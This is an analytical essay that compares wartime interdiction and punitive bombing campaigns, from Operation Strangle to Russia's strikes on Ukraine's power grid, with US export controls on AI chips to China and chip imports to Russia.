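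The German armies depended on railways, which crossed the mountains on bridges and viaducts. The Allies destroyed the bridges and viaducts faster than German engineers could repair them, so trains had to stop far from the front and trucks had to carry the loads the rest of the way. Allied fighter-bombers then made the roads too dangerous by day, and trucks that could move only at night made fewer trips. Mark finds that the Germans could barely replace the supplies they used, even on a quiet front. He thinks that with twice as many trucks they would have had few problems.

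Strangle failed in its stated aim of making the Germans withdraw. In the RAND case study *Operation STRANGLE (Italy, Spring 1944)*, Sallagar (1972) concludes that it hurt German supply less than planners had expected. Its main effect came when the Allied armies attacked in May and the Germans couldn't move their units to meet them. Mark rates its effect on supply more highly. Jeff Patton of the Warfare History Network says Strangle is one of the few campaigns in which the effects of interdiction can be observed on their own, but that its effectiveness is "very much in the eye of the beholder".

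In 1951 the US Air Force reused the name in Korea for attacks on the roads behind the Chinese and North Korean front, and later that summer it turned to the railways. The aim was again to deprive the enemy's armies of the supplies they needed to fight. American planners estimated that a Chinese division needed about 40 tons of supplies a day, roughly a tenth of what an American division used. Repair crews mended the track about as fast as the bombers cut it, and Chinese fighters and anti-aircraft guns kept the bombers from cutting it faster. Mark counts three interdiction campaigns in Korea that year and calls them all failures.

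Nobody outside China has had good figures for the tonnage that got through, but how much the enemy fired gives some idea of it. By American counts, Communist artillery and mortars fired about 8,000 rounds in July 1951 and more than 100,000 in May 1952, so they were not short of ammunition by then.

Some writers attribute the different results in Europe and Asia to Asian armies needing fewer supplies. The British air officer John Slessor had argued in 1936 that "the more highly organized the enemy is", the more vulnerable its supply will be, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Interdiction*. Mark agrees that consumption mattered but thinks other writers have relied on it too much. The German army had few trucks and relied heavily on railways, while the Chinese and North Vietnamese had more trucks relative to their needs. The attackers had also grown weaker. The Allies had nearly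 7,000 bombers and fighters suited to attacking supply lines for the invasion of Normandy, while the US Air Force entered the Korean War with 1,280 tactical aircraft and could not replace even fairly modest losses.

### The Ho Chi Minh Trail and Haiphong

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and tracks through the mountains of Laos. In August 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told a Senate subcommittee that the Communist forces in South Vietnam needed about 15 tons of supplies a day from outside, not counting men. He added that a few trucks could carry even five times as much. Other official estimates from those years were higher, but still in the tens of tons a day.

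From 1968 to 1972 the United States tried to close the Trail in a series of campaigns called Commando Hunt. Aircraft dropped sensors along the roads to detect passing trucks, and gunships with night-vision equipment attacked the trucks. Bombers tried to create "blocking belts" by cutting the road at chosen points and scattering mines around the gaps. Mark calls the belts' record dismal, because drivers on a road network can nearly always find a way round.

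Air Force commanders judged the campaign by the number of trucks destroyed. Crews counted a truck as destroyed on evidence such as a fire or an explosion seen from the air at night. For the dry season of 1970–71, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 16,000 trucks, which was more than North Vietnam owned by most estimates. Daylight photographs rarely showed enough wrecks to support the claims, and airmen joked that a "great Laotian truck eater" came out at night and ate the wrecks. Intelligence agencies in Washington discounted the figures by about three quarters.

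Even honest counts would have been a poor measure of the supplies getting through. To deliver 15 tons a day while losing nine tenths of its shipments, North Vietnam would have had to send 150 tons. That would have been wasteful but possible for a country whose allies replaced its trucks. Mark writes that North Vietnam's supply of vehicles was "inexhaustible" compared with the American ability to destroy them. The last campaign, Commando Hunt VII, ended early because North Vietnam invaded the South at the end of March 1972 with tanks and heavy artillery, which it had managed to supply despite four years of bombing.

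That invasion was an armoured offensive, which needed fuel and shells every day, whereas guerrillas can put off a battle until they have enough ammunition. The United States mined Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, in May 1972, and attacked the railways, roads and fuel depots between China and the front in an air campaign called Linebacker I. Pape contrasts this with Rolling Thunder, the bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968, which had failed. He considers the 1972 campaign at least a modest success because air power could defeat an armoured invasion.

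No one disputes that the mines stopped deliveries by sea, which American commanders put at about 250,000 tons a month. They also claimed that bombing had cut overland imports from 160,000 tons a month to 30,000, but Mark doubts that Linebacker I did much to slow supplies on land. Laser-guided bombs destroyed almost every major bridge in the North, yet trucks crowded the roads every night, and near the Chinese border they drove by day too. In September 1972 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies thought Hanoi could go on fighting at the same rate for two more years.

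Timing is another reason for doubt, since much of what the invading divisions used that spring must have left Haiphong before the mines went in. The offensive stalled as aircraft and South Vietnamese troops destroyed those divisions at the front, which could have happened even with the port open. Linebacker I is good evidence that an attacking army is easier to hurt than guerrillas, but much weaker evidence that closing a port starves it of supplies.

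### Japan's ships

Japan imported by sea nearly all its oil, all the bauxite for its aluminium, and much of its iron ore and food. American submarines, aircraft and mines sank or disabled 8.9 million of the 10.1 million tons of merchant shipping that Japan had at the start of the war or acquired during it. Submarines accounted for 55 per cent of the loss. By 1945 half the supplies that the army shipped from Japan were sunk, up from 17 per cent in 1943.

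Japan built more ships, started convoys, sent freight by rail and gave up its more distant sources, measures the Survey calls palliatives. Convoys had to wait for ships to gather and then sail at the speed of the slowest. These delays, together with detours, cut the freight each ship carried by 43 per cent in the closing months. Oil imports began to fall in August 1943 and had ended by April 1945. Bauxite imports dropped from 136,000 tons to 30,000 between the second and third quarters of 1944. Stocks and goods already in the factories sustained war production for a while, but it began to fall in November 1944, before the heavy bombing of Japanese cities. The Survey judged that by August 1945 production would have been 40 to 50 per cent below its peak even without air attacks on the home islands.

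From late March 1945, American bombers also laid more than 12,000 mines in Japanese harbours and straits. Sallagar (1974), in *Lessons from an Aerial Mining Campaign (Operation "Starvation")*, reports that traffic into the main industrial ports fell from over 800,000 tons in March to about 250,000 in July. Estimates of the shipping the mines sank or badly damaged range from 700,000 to 1,250,000 tons. Sallagar warns that Japanese officials lost or burned many records and often blamed a torpedo when they weren't sure what had sunk a ship.

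The mines also delayed ships they didn't hit. After each drop, port officials normally suspended traffic until crews had swept a channel, and ships couldn't make up the days they spent waiting. A minefield works largely by making port officials cautious. Chip rules can have a similar effect, because an exporter unsure whether a sale is legal may hold the shipment until its lawyers have an answer.

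### Who goes without

The mining campaign was called Starvation because its planners meant to cut off raw materials and then food, partly to weaken the civilian will to fight. Average consumption in Japan fell from around 2,000 calories a day before the war to 1,680 by the summer of 1945. Shrader (1997) explains in *Targeting National Security* that Pape's definition of punishment includes blockades that deprive civilians of food. The same mines could therefore serve both denial, by stopping iron ore, and punishment, by stopping rice.

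The target government has a large say in whether a shortage falls on its war effort or its civilians, because it allocates what is left. In the spring of 1945 Japan gave up its last shipments of iron ore to make room for food and salt. Germany at first did the opposite. The raids on its oil plants also cut the supply of nitrogen, used in both explosives and fertiliser, and officials protected explosives by reducing agriculture's share from 54 per cent to nothing. A few weeks before the surrender, Speer decided that the war was lost and gave nitrogen back to the farms.

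The British blockade of Germany in the First World War is the hardest case to classify. Mass armies used between one third and two thirds of their countries' resources, according to *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (2020), so there was no clear line between the army's supplies and everyone else's. Britain first blocked goods of military use, then from March 1915 tried to stop all German trade, including food. By most estimates, German imports fell by more than half.

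Before the war Germany imported between a fifth and a third of its food, depending on how one counts, and grew the rest. Then the army took horses and men from the farms, the munitions industry took the nitrogen they used as fertilizer, and the potato crop failed in 1916. By 1917 the official ration fell at times to about 1,000 calories a day. In December 1918, while Germany was asking for the blockade to end, its health office blamed the blockade for 763,000 civilian deaths. A later study put the number at 424,000. Nobody can say how many of these people would have lived if Germany had managed its farms and rationing better.

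Meanwhile the German army ate better than civilians, and in the spring of 1918 it launched its largest offensive in the west since the start of the war. The blockade had hurt the population long before it stopped the troops. After the armistice, when Germany could hardly have gone back to war, the Allies kept the blockade until July 1919, although they let in food from late March. By then the blockade was mainly a way to make Germany sign the peace treaty, a form of coercion by punishment.

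Chip controls won't starve anyone, but they also leave a government to choose who goes without. If China reserves the best chips for its armed forces and a few leading laboratories, the shortage will fall on start-ups, universities and ordinary customers. The controls could then remove most of the supply and still barely affect the military projects that most worry the US government.

### Do the conditions for success hold for chips?

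Mark lists eight conditions that helped interdiction succeed, including high consumption, few routes and steady pressure. The campaigns against bearings, oil and shipping suggest two more, small stocks and a lack of substitutes.

High consumption helps the attacker because an army that uses everything it receives can't build up a reserve or wait for slow deliveries. Neither limit applies to a buyer of chips, since each delivery adds to a lasting stock, and a chip that spends six extra months on a roundabout route loses only a tenth of a five-year working life.

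The chip supply chain has only a few advanced foundries, memory makers and lithography suppliers such as ASML, which are comparable to the railway viaducts of Italy, but it has many resellers and shell companies, which are more like the roads of Laos. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 smuggled chips would weigh about 160 tonnes, or less than half a tonne a day over a year. The guerrillas in South Vietnam needed more than thirty times as much. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, closing most of the smuggling routes does little to reduce so small a flow if the remaining routes have enough spare capacity.

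Germany used substitutes to keep up production after the raids on its ball-bearing plants, but Japan had no substitute for oil. AI chips fall somewhere between ball bearings and oil in how easily they can be replaced, and much depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

Stockpiles are a bigger problem for chip controls than they were for any of the wartime bombing campaigns. Germany's oil reserves ran out in six months, while Chinese companies can still draw on the ageing A800 and H800 chips they bought lawfully in 2022 and 2023.

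Sustained effort is the condition most within Washington's control. Schweinfurt recovered when the bombing paused for four months, and Washington's own record on chips is poor. It left the A800 and H800 on sale for a year, dropped the Diffusion Rule, and in January 2026 eased its policy on H200-class chips. Each decision may have had good commercial or diplomatic reasons, but each also gave Chinese buyers time or a new source of chips.

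In Italy, the interdiction of March and April had its effect in May, when Allied armies attacked and forced the Germans to move and fight. Pape considers strong pressure on the ground essential in most cases, because it makes an enemy expose itself. Chip controls have no such offensive, and the closest equivalent is commercial competition, which pushes Chinese developers to train larger models and serve more users than they otherwise would. American companies create that pressure for their own reasons, and BIS can't control its timing.

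Mark's list also includes good intelligence and air superiority, by which he means largely unimpeded access to the enemy's airspace. He knows of no successful campaign in which the attacker still had to fight for that access. American officials can't enter a data centre in China to count its chips, and they need the government's consent to do so in Malaysia or Singapore. They have one advantage over the pilots who searched for trucks in the dark, because nearly every chip they are looking for has a serial number and a manufacturer that recorded its first sale.

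On these comparisons, controlling chipmaking machines and factories looks more like the oil campaign, and pursuing individual shipments looks more like Commando Hunt.

### Few cases and mixed causes

The list of conditions is less reliable than it looks, because nobody can work out from Mark's eleven campaigns how much each condition contributed. Eight conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 256 ways. The conditions also occurred in groups. In Italy and France, the enemy depended on railways, used a lot of supplies and had lost control of the air. In Korea and Laos, it had trucks, needed few supplies and could shoot back.

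The failures are also less well documented than the successes, because Mark had German files for his seven Second World War campaigns but no Chinese or Vietnamese files for Korea and Vietnam. He describes the chapters on those two wars as more conjectural. All eleven campaigns are American or Anglo-American, and commanders chose most of the targets because they thought they could cut them off.

Even with complete records, historians can't separate the effects of causes that acted together. By the summer of 1945 many Japanese oil refineries had been bombed, but most of them had no oil left to refine. The Survey's estimate of what the blockade would have done without the bombing is an informed opinion. Sallagar, who thinks highly of the mining campaign, accepts that no single cause explains Japan's collapse.

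The Air Force's chief historian wrote in his foreword to Mark's study that precision weapons had made the earlier campaigns "historical anecdote, not historical prediction". Mark is more cautious, because in 1972 such weapons brought down North Vietnam's bridges but the trucks kept moving.

These campaigns are a weaker guide to peacetime trade than to other wars, because in none of them did the attacker's own companies make the goods and want to sell them to the enemy. The closest parallel is the neutral trade of the First World War, when Dutch and Danish merchants could profit by passing imports on to Germany. Britain limited neutral countries' imports to roughly their own needs, blacklisted firms that traded with the enemy, and relied on a private Dutch company, the Netherlands Overseas Trust, to guarantee that cargoes would stay in the Netherlands. In that part of the blockade, Britain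 kept goods from Germany by threatening the business of neutral merchants.

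## Punitive bombing: case histories and statistical comparisons

Attempts to bomb governments into submission provide the largest body of evidence on whether one state can change another's policy by hurting its people. Most of these governments endured the bombing, but giving in would have meant losing a war, a province or their hold on power, while a Dutch merchant who stopped selling to Germany in 1915 lost some profit. The evidence is also hard to interpret because the attacker was nearly always trying to defeat the enemy's army at the same time.

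The idea of punitive bombing came out of the First World War. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series of essays on military history, traces it to a desperate wish never to repeat the stalemate of the trenches. German airships and bombers made about a hundred raids on Britain, dropped 280 tons of bombs and killed some 1,400 people. Britain stayed in the war, but advocates of bombing could still argue that the raids had been too small.

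The Italian officer Giulio Douhet predicted in the 1920s that bombing a few big cities would terrify the inhabitants, public order would collapse, and the people would rise up and make their government end the war. Hugh Trenchard, the first chief of Britain's Royal Air Force, put the effect of bombing on morale at twenty times its material effect. *Bombing to Win* (Pape 1996) recounts that he expected the French to "squeal before we did" in a bombing contest. Both men assumed that bombing would break people's will, and that people in that state could force their government to stop fighting.

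### German cities

From February 1942 the Royal Air Force had orders to target the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. From January 1943 the Allies publicly demanded unconditional surrender. That July, British bombers started a firestorm in Hamburg that helped kill nearly 40,000 people in a little over a week. The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Allied bombs killed at least 305,000 German civilians during the war and left 7.5 million homeless. Most later estimates of the death toll are higher.

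In the summer of 1945 the Survey's staff interviewed about 3,700 Germans. Roughly nine in ten named the bombing as the hardest thing they had to bear, and the Survey concluded that it had made people frightened, apathetic and more certain of defeat. So Douhet was largely right about morale, but Germans kept working as long as they had factories to work in. They could not act on their loss of faith in Hitler without facing the police, and many had to spend their energy finding food and shelter. Morale was hardly lower in cities that had received 30,000 tons of bombs on average than in cities that had received 6,000.

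Germany fought on until Allied armies had overrun it, which is evidence against Pape's theory as well as Douhet's. By 1945 the German army had no prospect of holding the country, and Pape's theory predicts that a government in that position will give in. He counts the case as a failure of his theory. One likely reason Germany did not surrender earlier is that Nazi leaders could expect only prison or execution if it did.

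### Japanese cities and the dispute over the surrender

On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers burned about sixteen square miles of Tokyo and killed roughly 80,000 to 100,000 people. By August they had attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed about 40 per cent of their built-up area. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that around 330,000 people died, including those killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

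According to the Survey's interviews, the share of Japanese who thought their country could not win rose from 10 per cent in December 1944 to 68 per cent just before the surrender. More than half of them gave air attack as the main reason. But the decision to surrender belonged to the emperor and a six-man war council, none of whom had to answer to the public. Pape thinks the fire raids made little difference to the outcome. The blockade had already shut down Japan's main industries, and the government was willing to accept the civilian deaths. In his view, the bombers would have been more useful laying mines.

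The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria a few hours later, and the United States dropped a second atomic bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Even after these three shocks, the council split three to three over the terms it would accept. The emperor sided with those who wanted to surrender, that night and again on 14 August.

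Historians still disagree about which shock mattered most in Japan's surrender. Sadao Asada argued in 1998 that it was the atomic bomb, partly because it let army leaders blame defeat on the enemy's science rather than on their own soldiers. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gave more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended Tokyo's hope that Moscow would help negotiate a peace. Pape stresses that Japan could no longer defend its home islands. Shrader offers a broader explanation, that Japan was losing national security faster than it could restore it.

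The emperor's statements support more than one side. In his broadcast of 15 August he spoke of a new and most cruel bomb, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet entry and not the bomb. He probably gave each audience the reason it would most easily accept. The Survey judged that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before November without any of the three shocks, but many later historians have found this too confident. The months of fire raids before August are clearer evidence, because Japan suffered enormous punishment and did not surrender.

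### Rolling Thunder and Linebacker II

The United States bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 to the end of October 1968 in Operation Rolling Thunder. Aircraft dropped about 640,000 tons of bombs and, by an American estimate, killed some 52,000 civilians. Washington wanted Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam, but it also wanted to slow the movement of men and supplies and encourage the government in Saigon. Some advisers favoured increasing the pressure gradually so that Hanoi would fear worse to come, while many generals wanted to strike hard from the start. President Lyndon Johnson approved targets himself and for long periods kept aircraft away from Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and the Chinese border.

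Rolling Thunder therefore doesn't test punishment cleanly. Opponents of punishment can say that inflicting pain failed to coerce Hanoi, and opponents of denial can say the same about attacking supplies. For decades afterwards, air force officers blamed the failure on Johnson's restrictions. Pape rejects the officers' explanation because the military targets were nearly the same in the more successful campaign of 1972.

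Supporters of heavy bombing prefer to cite Linebacker II. Peace talks in Paris broke down in mid-December 1972, and from 18 to 29 December American B-52s dropped about 15,000 tons of bombs on targets around Hanoi and Haiphong. North Vietnamese forces shot down fifteen of the bombers, and Hanoi reported about 1,600 civilian deaths. North Vietnam agreed to resume talks, and the parties signed a peace agreement on 27 January 1973.

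Hanoi had already accepted much the same terms in October, before the eleven days of bombing in Linebacker II, and the strongest objections had come from South Vietnam, Washington's ally. The agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. John Negroponte, an aide at the talks, remarked that "we bombed the North Vietnamese into accepting our concessions." Linebacker II shows at most that punishment can get a government to sign an agreement it was already close to accepting. The bombing also followed the defeat of North Vietnam's invasion that year, and Pape counts all of 1972 as one case.

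### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw his forces from the province of Kosovo and let in international troops. NATO first attacked air defences and army units, but he did not give in, and it increasingly bombed bridges, factories and the electricity grid. He accepted NATO's terms on 3 June 1999, before any NATO ground invasion.

Kosovo is the best modern case for punishment. Stephen Hosmer of RAND concluded in a 2001 report that Milošević gave in chiefly because he expected much heavier bombing of Serbia's economy if he refused, and feared for his own position. Pape accepts that Kosovo is the one case in a century in which hurting civilians may have had a coercive effect, but he finds it more likely that Milošević feared a ground invasion. The bombs had killed about 500 Serb civilians, few by the standards of earlier campaigns,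 and NATO was hitting fewer new targets each week. Meanwhile, NATO had placed more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and was widening roads in Albania to carry their supplies.

As evidence, Pape quotes the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who warned of NATO's invasion plan after he met Milošević on 8 June. Belgrade had accepted the terms five days earlier, so the warning is better evidence of why Milošević kept the agreement than of why he made it. Russia had also stopped supporting his refusal, and NATO had softened its demands. The draft that Serbia rejected before the war would have let NATO troops move freely through all of Yugoslavia, while the final terms confined them to Kosovo and put the province under United Nations authority. Punishment may well have succeeded in Kosovo, but it was combined with a threat of invasion, diplomatic isolation and a smaller demand.

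### Ukraine's power system

On 10 October 2022 Russia began a campaign of missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply. Moscow was demanding that Ukraine give up four provinces Russia claimed and stay out of NATO. In the first winter Russian forces mostly hit transformers and substations. In the spring of 2024 they attacked power stations, and from early 2025 they also attacked gas production on a large scale. The International Energy Agency calculated that by mid-2024 Ukraine had lost more than two thirds of its pre-war generating capacity, counting the plants under Russian occupation. In January 2026, during a hard frost, one attack left about 6,000 apartment blocks in Kyiv without heating, roughly half the city's total.

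Ukrainians got by with generators, imported electricity, spare parts from across Europe and crews who repaired the same substations repeatedly. At the end of that winter, the fourth under attack, their government still had not accepted Moscow's terms.

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that the share of Ukrainians willing to give up territory for peace rose from 8 per cent in December 2022, after two months of blackouts, to 38 per cent two years later. But in those two years Ukraine's counter-offensive failed, its casualties mounted and American support came into doubt, so nobody can say how much the power cuts contributed to the change. The attacks also had military effects, because they interrupted arms production and used up Ukraine's scarce air-defence missiles. Any later settlement would be hard to credit to the blackouts, because Russian troops were attacking on the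 ground throughout.

### Why suffering rarely becomes a concession

Douhet's reasoning usually fails at the step where the public is supposed to put pressure on the government. People who have lost their homes depend on the state for food, shelter and repairs, so they are in a poor position to overthrow it. Under a dictatorship, they also risk being shot for trying. In a democracy they can protest or vote, but in London in 1940 and Kyiv in 2022, most people blamed the country bombing them.

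Bombing can also lead people to fight for the side being bombed. One North Vietnamese soldier recalled that he immediately decided to go south and fight after an American bomb killed the woman he was going to marry. Dell and Querubin (2017) quote him in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, along with a communist official who said the Vietnamese had never been so united as when the United States was bombing them. The official had reasons to say this even if it wasn't true, but similar reports come from nearly every campaign.

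High stakes also make punitive bombing less effective. Leaders who expect to lose their country or their lives if they surrender will endure almost any raid, and an attacker who has already burned the cities has little left to threaten.

Planners have rarely thought through how bombing would produce the political result they wanted. Pape went through thousands of planning documents and found many studies of how to destroy targets, but none that spent more than a page on that question. He adds that governments have often disguised punishment as something else. The British government publicly denied that it was bombing German cities indiscriminately. In Korea, American planners added transport targets to raids on dams so that they could claim a military purpose. Counts based on official aims will therefore understate how often governments have used punishment.

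### The cases for punishment, and the nuclear exception

In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 850 people, and the Dutch army surrendered that evening under the threat of more raids. *Does punishment work?* lists earlier examples used by John Warden, an American air strategist and one of Pape's critics: Athens, which accepted Sparta's terms when it faced the loss of its grain; besieged cities that opened their gates; and Germany, which accepted the Versailles treaty under blockade.

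Each of these governments gave in under pressure on civilians, but each had also lost the means to fight. German tanks had broken through the Dutch defences, and Sparta had destroyed the Athenian fleet. A siege starves the garrison along with everyone else. By 1919 Germany no longer had an army that could resume the war. These examples refute the claim that punishment never contributes, but they don't show that it works on a government that can still resist.

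Punishment is more likely to work in smaller disputes. In 1934 British aircraft bombed the Quteibi, a tribe near Aden, to make its leaders pay a fine of 500 dollars and hand over some men who had raided a caravan. Three tribesmen died while trying to take apart an unexploded bomb. The tribe gave in after about two months. Pape leaves such episodes out of his data because a target may comply with a minor demand under little or no pressure.

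Pape makes an exception for nuclear weapons, and he counts four successes for nuclear threats: Japan in August 1945, the Korean armistice in 1953, the Suez crisis in 1956, when Moscow threatened Britain and France, and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. All four have rival explanations. Stalin, who had wanted the Korean War to continue, died four months before the armistice. At Suez, the United States refused to support the British pound until British troops left. Over Cuba, President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Pape thinks that nuclear powers will rarely attempt nuclear coercion against each other, because both sides fear the same escalation, and that the side with more at stake will tend to prevail.

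### Pape's forty cases

Pape's study covers 33 disputes between 1917 and 1991 in which one side used or threatened strategic bombing to coerce the other. In seven of them, the target's military or civilian vulnerability changed partway through, so he split each into two cases, making 40 in total. Germany, for example, appears once for 1942–44 and again for 1945. This is why a summary of *Bombing to Win* refers to "over thirty air campaigns" while his 2022 article refers to 40 cases.

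Pape included a dispute only if it involved important interests, neither side had a monopoly of force, and the target understood the threat. He counted a case as a success if the target met the attacker's demands before final defeat. He then rated civilian and military vulnerability from low to very high. Civilian vulnerability was high if at least 1 per cent of the population might die despite the best precautions, and very high at 5 per cent. Military vulnerability was high if the target could not be sure of holding or taking the disputed territory even with extra effort, and very high if failure was close to certain.

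In the table below, "high" includes "very high", and the last column leaves out the four nuclear cases.

| Civilian vulnerability | Military vulnerability | Successes, all 40 cases | Successes, 36 conventional cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| High | Medium or low | 2 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Medium or low | High | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Medium or low | Medium or low | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

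Among the conventional cases, no government gave in unless its military vulnerability was high. The overall success rate was one third whether or not civilian suffering was high. Punishment succeeded without high military vulnerability only in Korea in 1953 and Suez, so the statistical case for Pape's nuclear exception depends on two crises that have other good explanations.

Pape's theory correctly predicts 37 of the 40 outcomes, and he calculates that the chance of coin tosses doing as well is less than one in a thousand. But coin tossing is a weak baseline, because predicting failure every time would be right in 24 cases. The cases are also not independent, since about a third come from the Second World War and seven disputes appear twice.

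The ratings are a bigger worry. Military vulnerability depends on what leaders expected, and a scholar who knows that a government surrendered may easily conclude that its leaders had lost hope. At the top of the scale, military failure is nearly certain, so the theory is partly a claim that governments stop fighting when they are about to lose. Even so, the zeros in the last column are striking, and many ratings would have to be wrong to remove the pattern.

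### Fifty-three attempts, 1917 to 1999

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, examined every attempt at aerial coercion they could identify up to the Kosovo war. They defined coercion as a threat to hurt a target unless it met a demand, and success as a change in the target's behaviour. According to Reason's *Why Bombing Syria Isn't Likely to Work*, they counted 53 cases, of which 19 (36 per cent) succeeded.

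They used a probit model, which estimates how each of several factors changes the probability of success when the others stay the same. Higher military vulnerability made success more likely, while civilian vulnerability had no effect. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded that the target change its leaders. Whether the target was a democracy made no difference. This counts against Douhet, because if suffering worked through public opinion, elected governments should give in more often than dictators.

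Horowitz and Reiter's study supports Pape with a larger sample and a better method, but it covers much of the same history, so it isn't independent confirmation. With 53 cases, "no effect" means only that they could not detect one. An attacker may also choose to bomb civilians because the enemy looks especially stubborn, which would make punishment look less effective than it is.

### What a rounding rule revealed in Vietnam

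Dell and Querubin found something close to such an experiment in South Vietnam, where the United States was bombing areas that its ally was trying to govern. American advisers answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A computer turned the answers into scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to the nearest whole number and combined them into a single security grade from A to E. Planners saw only the final grade, which was one factor in choosing where to bomb.

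The rounding made the choice partly arbitrary. A score of 4.4999 became a 4 and 4.5001 became a 5, so two hamlets in nearly the same condition could get different grades. The one with the lower grade was more likely to have bombs fall nearby. If the two then developed differently, the bombing is the most likely explanation, because they were otherwise almost identical.

The computer never printed the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from old computer tapes and from uncatalogued papers at an army base in Washington. They compared hamlets just above and just below the cut-offs. The two groups had been similar before they were graded. The grades did not seem to affect where ground troops went, and during a trial in 1969, when the computer produced grades but planners did not receive them, falling below a cut-off made no difference.

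Bombing helped the insurgents. Compared with no bombing, the average amount raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, in a sample where 38 per cent had one. It also raised the probability that the insurgents' political organisation was active by 25 points and lowered the probability that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Nearby villages showed little sign of the opposite effect, so the bombing had not simply moved guerrillas from one village to another.

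Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) found in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* that bombing "systematically shifted control in favor of the Viet Cong insurgents" (quoted in The Journalist's Resource). Dell and Querubin consider that study's method weaker because it used earlier insurgent strength to isolate the effect of bombing on later strength. The evidence from other wars is mixed. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, where Russian soldiers, often drunk, shelled villages more or less at random, and the shelled villages afterwards produced fewer attacks.

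The Vietnamese result applies to places that planners bombed because of a rounding error. Planners with good intelligence about an enemy base would have bombed it whatever its grade. The study therefore measures the effect of punishment based on poor information, and only on villagers, not on the leaders in Hanoi.

The villagers also often could not comply. American leaflets showed a ruined village and warned that the same would happen to supporters of the Viet Cong. Unarmed farmers had no way to expel armed guerrillas, and the leaflets fell so widely that villagers could not tell whether their village was really on a target list.

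### Threats that never became campaigns

All the studies of bombing share the selection effect that *Does punishment work?* describes. Suppose that in 100 disputes a powerful state threatens to bomb a weaker one. In 60, the target has little at stake and gives in. In another 30, the powerful state carries out the threat, and 3 of those targets then yield. In the last 10, it is bluffing and does not bomb. A historian who counts bombing campaigns will find 3 successes in 30, or 10 per cent, although targets yielded in 63 of the 100 disputes.

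These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A threat that works may leave no trace except that a government quietly drops a plan. Some successful threats are documented, though. In March 1939 Hermann Göring told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that the German air force would destroy Prague, and Hácha signed his country over to Germany before dawn. Pape's list does not include this case, perhaps because Czechoslovakia had already lost its fortified border and could hardly resist.

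The selection bias is only partial. Pape includes several threats that were never carried out, such as Germany's threat to Britain and France during the Munich crisis of 1938. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because a government may not make a threat it expects to fail, which keeps likely failures out of the record. Still, the evidence from Pape and from Horowitz and Reiter mainly shows what happens after a determined target has heard the threat and refused, and much less about targets that avoided reaching that point.

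### From governments to chip traders

If China's leaders regard computing power as vital, the history of punitive bombing suggests that tariffs or sanctions are unlikely to persuade them to stop seeking it. Japan's government endured the burning of its cities for five months. The comparison is loose, though, because Japan was being asked to surrender the whole country, and the penalty needed to make a state give up smuggled chips should be smaller. We can't estimate how much smaller from the statistical studies, because Pape left out disputes over minor interests and the others did not examine trade.

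Transit countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which have less at stake, are in a position more like that of the Quteibi.

Punishment acts more directly on a trader than on any of these governments, and that difference matters more than the size of the stakes. In Germany and Japan, the people who suffered had no power over the decision to surrender. A broker who decides whether to ship servers to a front company will pay the fine or serve the sentence himself, so punishment can change his decision without the public having to defy the police and persuade a cabinet. The link is weaker in a large company, where a salesman may collect his commission years before the shareholders pay the penalty. But nationalism seldom affects the decision, and a trader can usually sell something else.

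The bombing of Vietnamese villages suggests that punishing traders for violations they could not have prevented may backfire. If BIS penalises a data centre for a hidden customer that no reasonable check would have found, other operators cannot be sure of avoiding punishment, and some may buy from Huawei rather than take the risk. The reaction to fines should be much milder than the reaction to bombs, which cause grief and hatred that fines do not. Still, the threat of punishment works best when officials have good information about who broke the rules.

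Selection effects also matter for traders. Prosecutors' files include only smugglers whom the threat of prison failed to stop, and omit distributors who read about an arrest and turned down the next suspicious order.

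## Trade data and estimates of the chips that get through

Trade controls usually leave better records than night raids on trucks do, because both the exporting and importing countries count what crosses the border. Records of the ordinary chips used in Russian weapons are good enough to compare imports before and after a ban, and before and after Washington threatened the banks that handled the payments. Nobody outside government has such records for AI chips in China, and the upper bound of the most detailed smuggling estimate is more than five times the lower bound.

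### Russia's imports after February 2022

The United States and its allies banned most semiconductor exports to Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Later that year, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 different foreign components, most of them from American companies. Many were cheap parts also used in consumer goods.

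Russia's chip imports collapsed in the spring of 2022 but recovered within months. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, put them at about 2.5 billion dollars for 2022, up from 1.8 billion in 2021. The institute also tracked "battlefield goods", products that Western governments list because they keep turning up in Russian weapons. It reported in January 2024 that Russia had bought 8.8 billion dollars' worth in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than before the invasion. Imports of a wider group of components useful to the arms industry fell by about 30 per cent.

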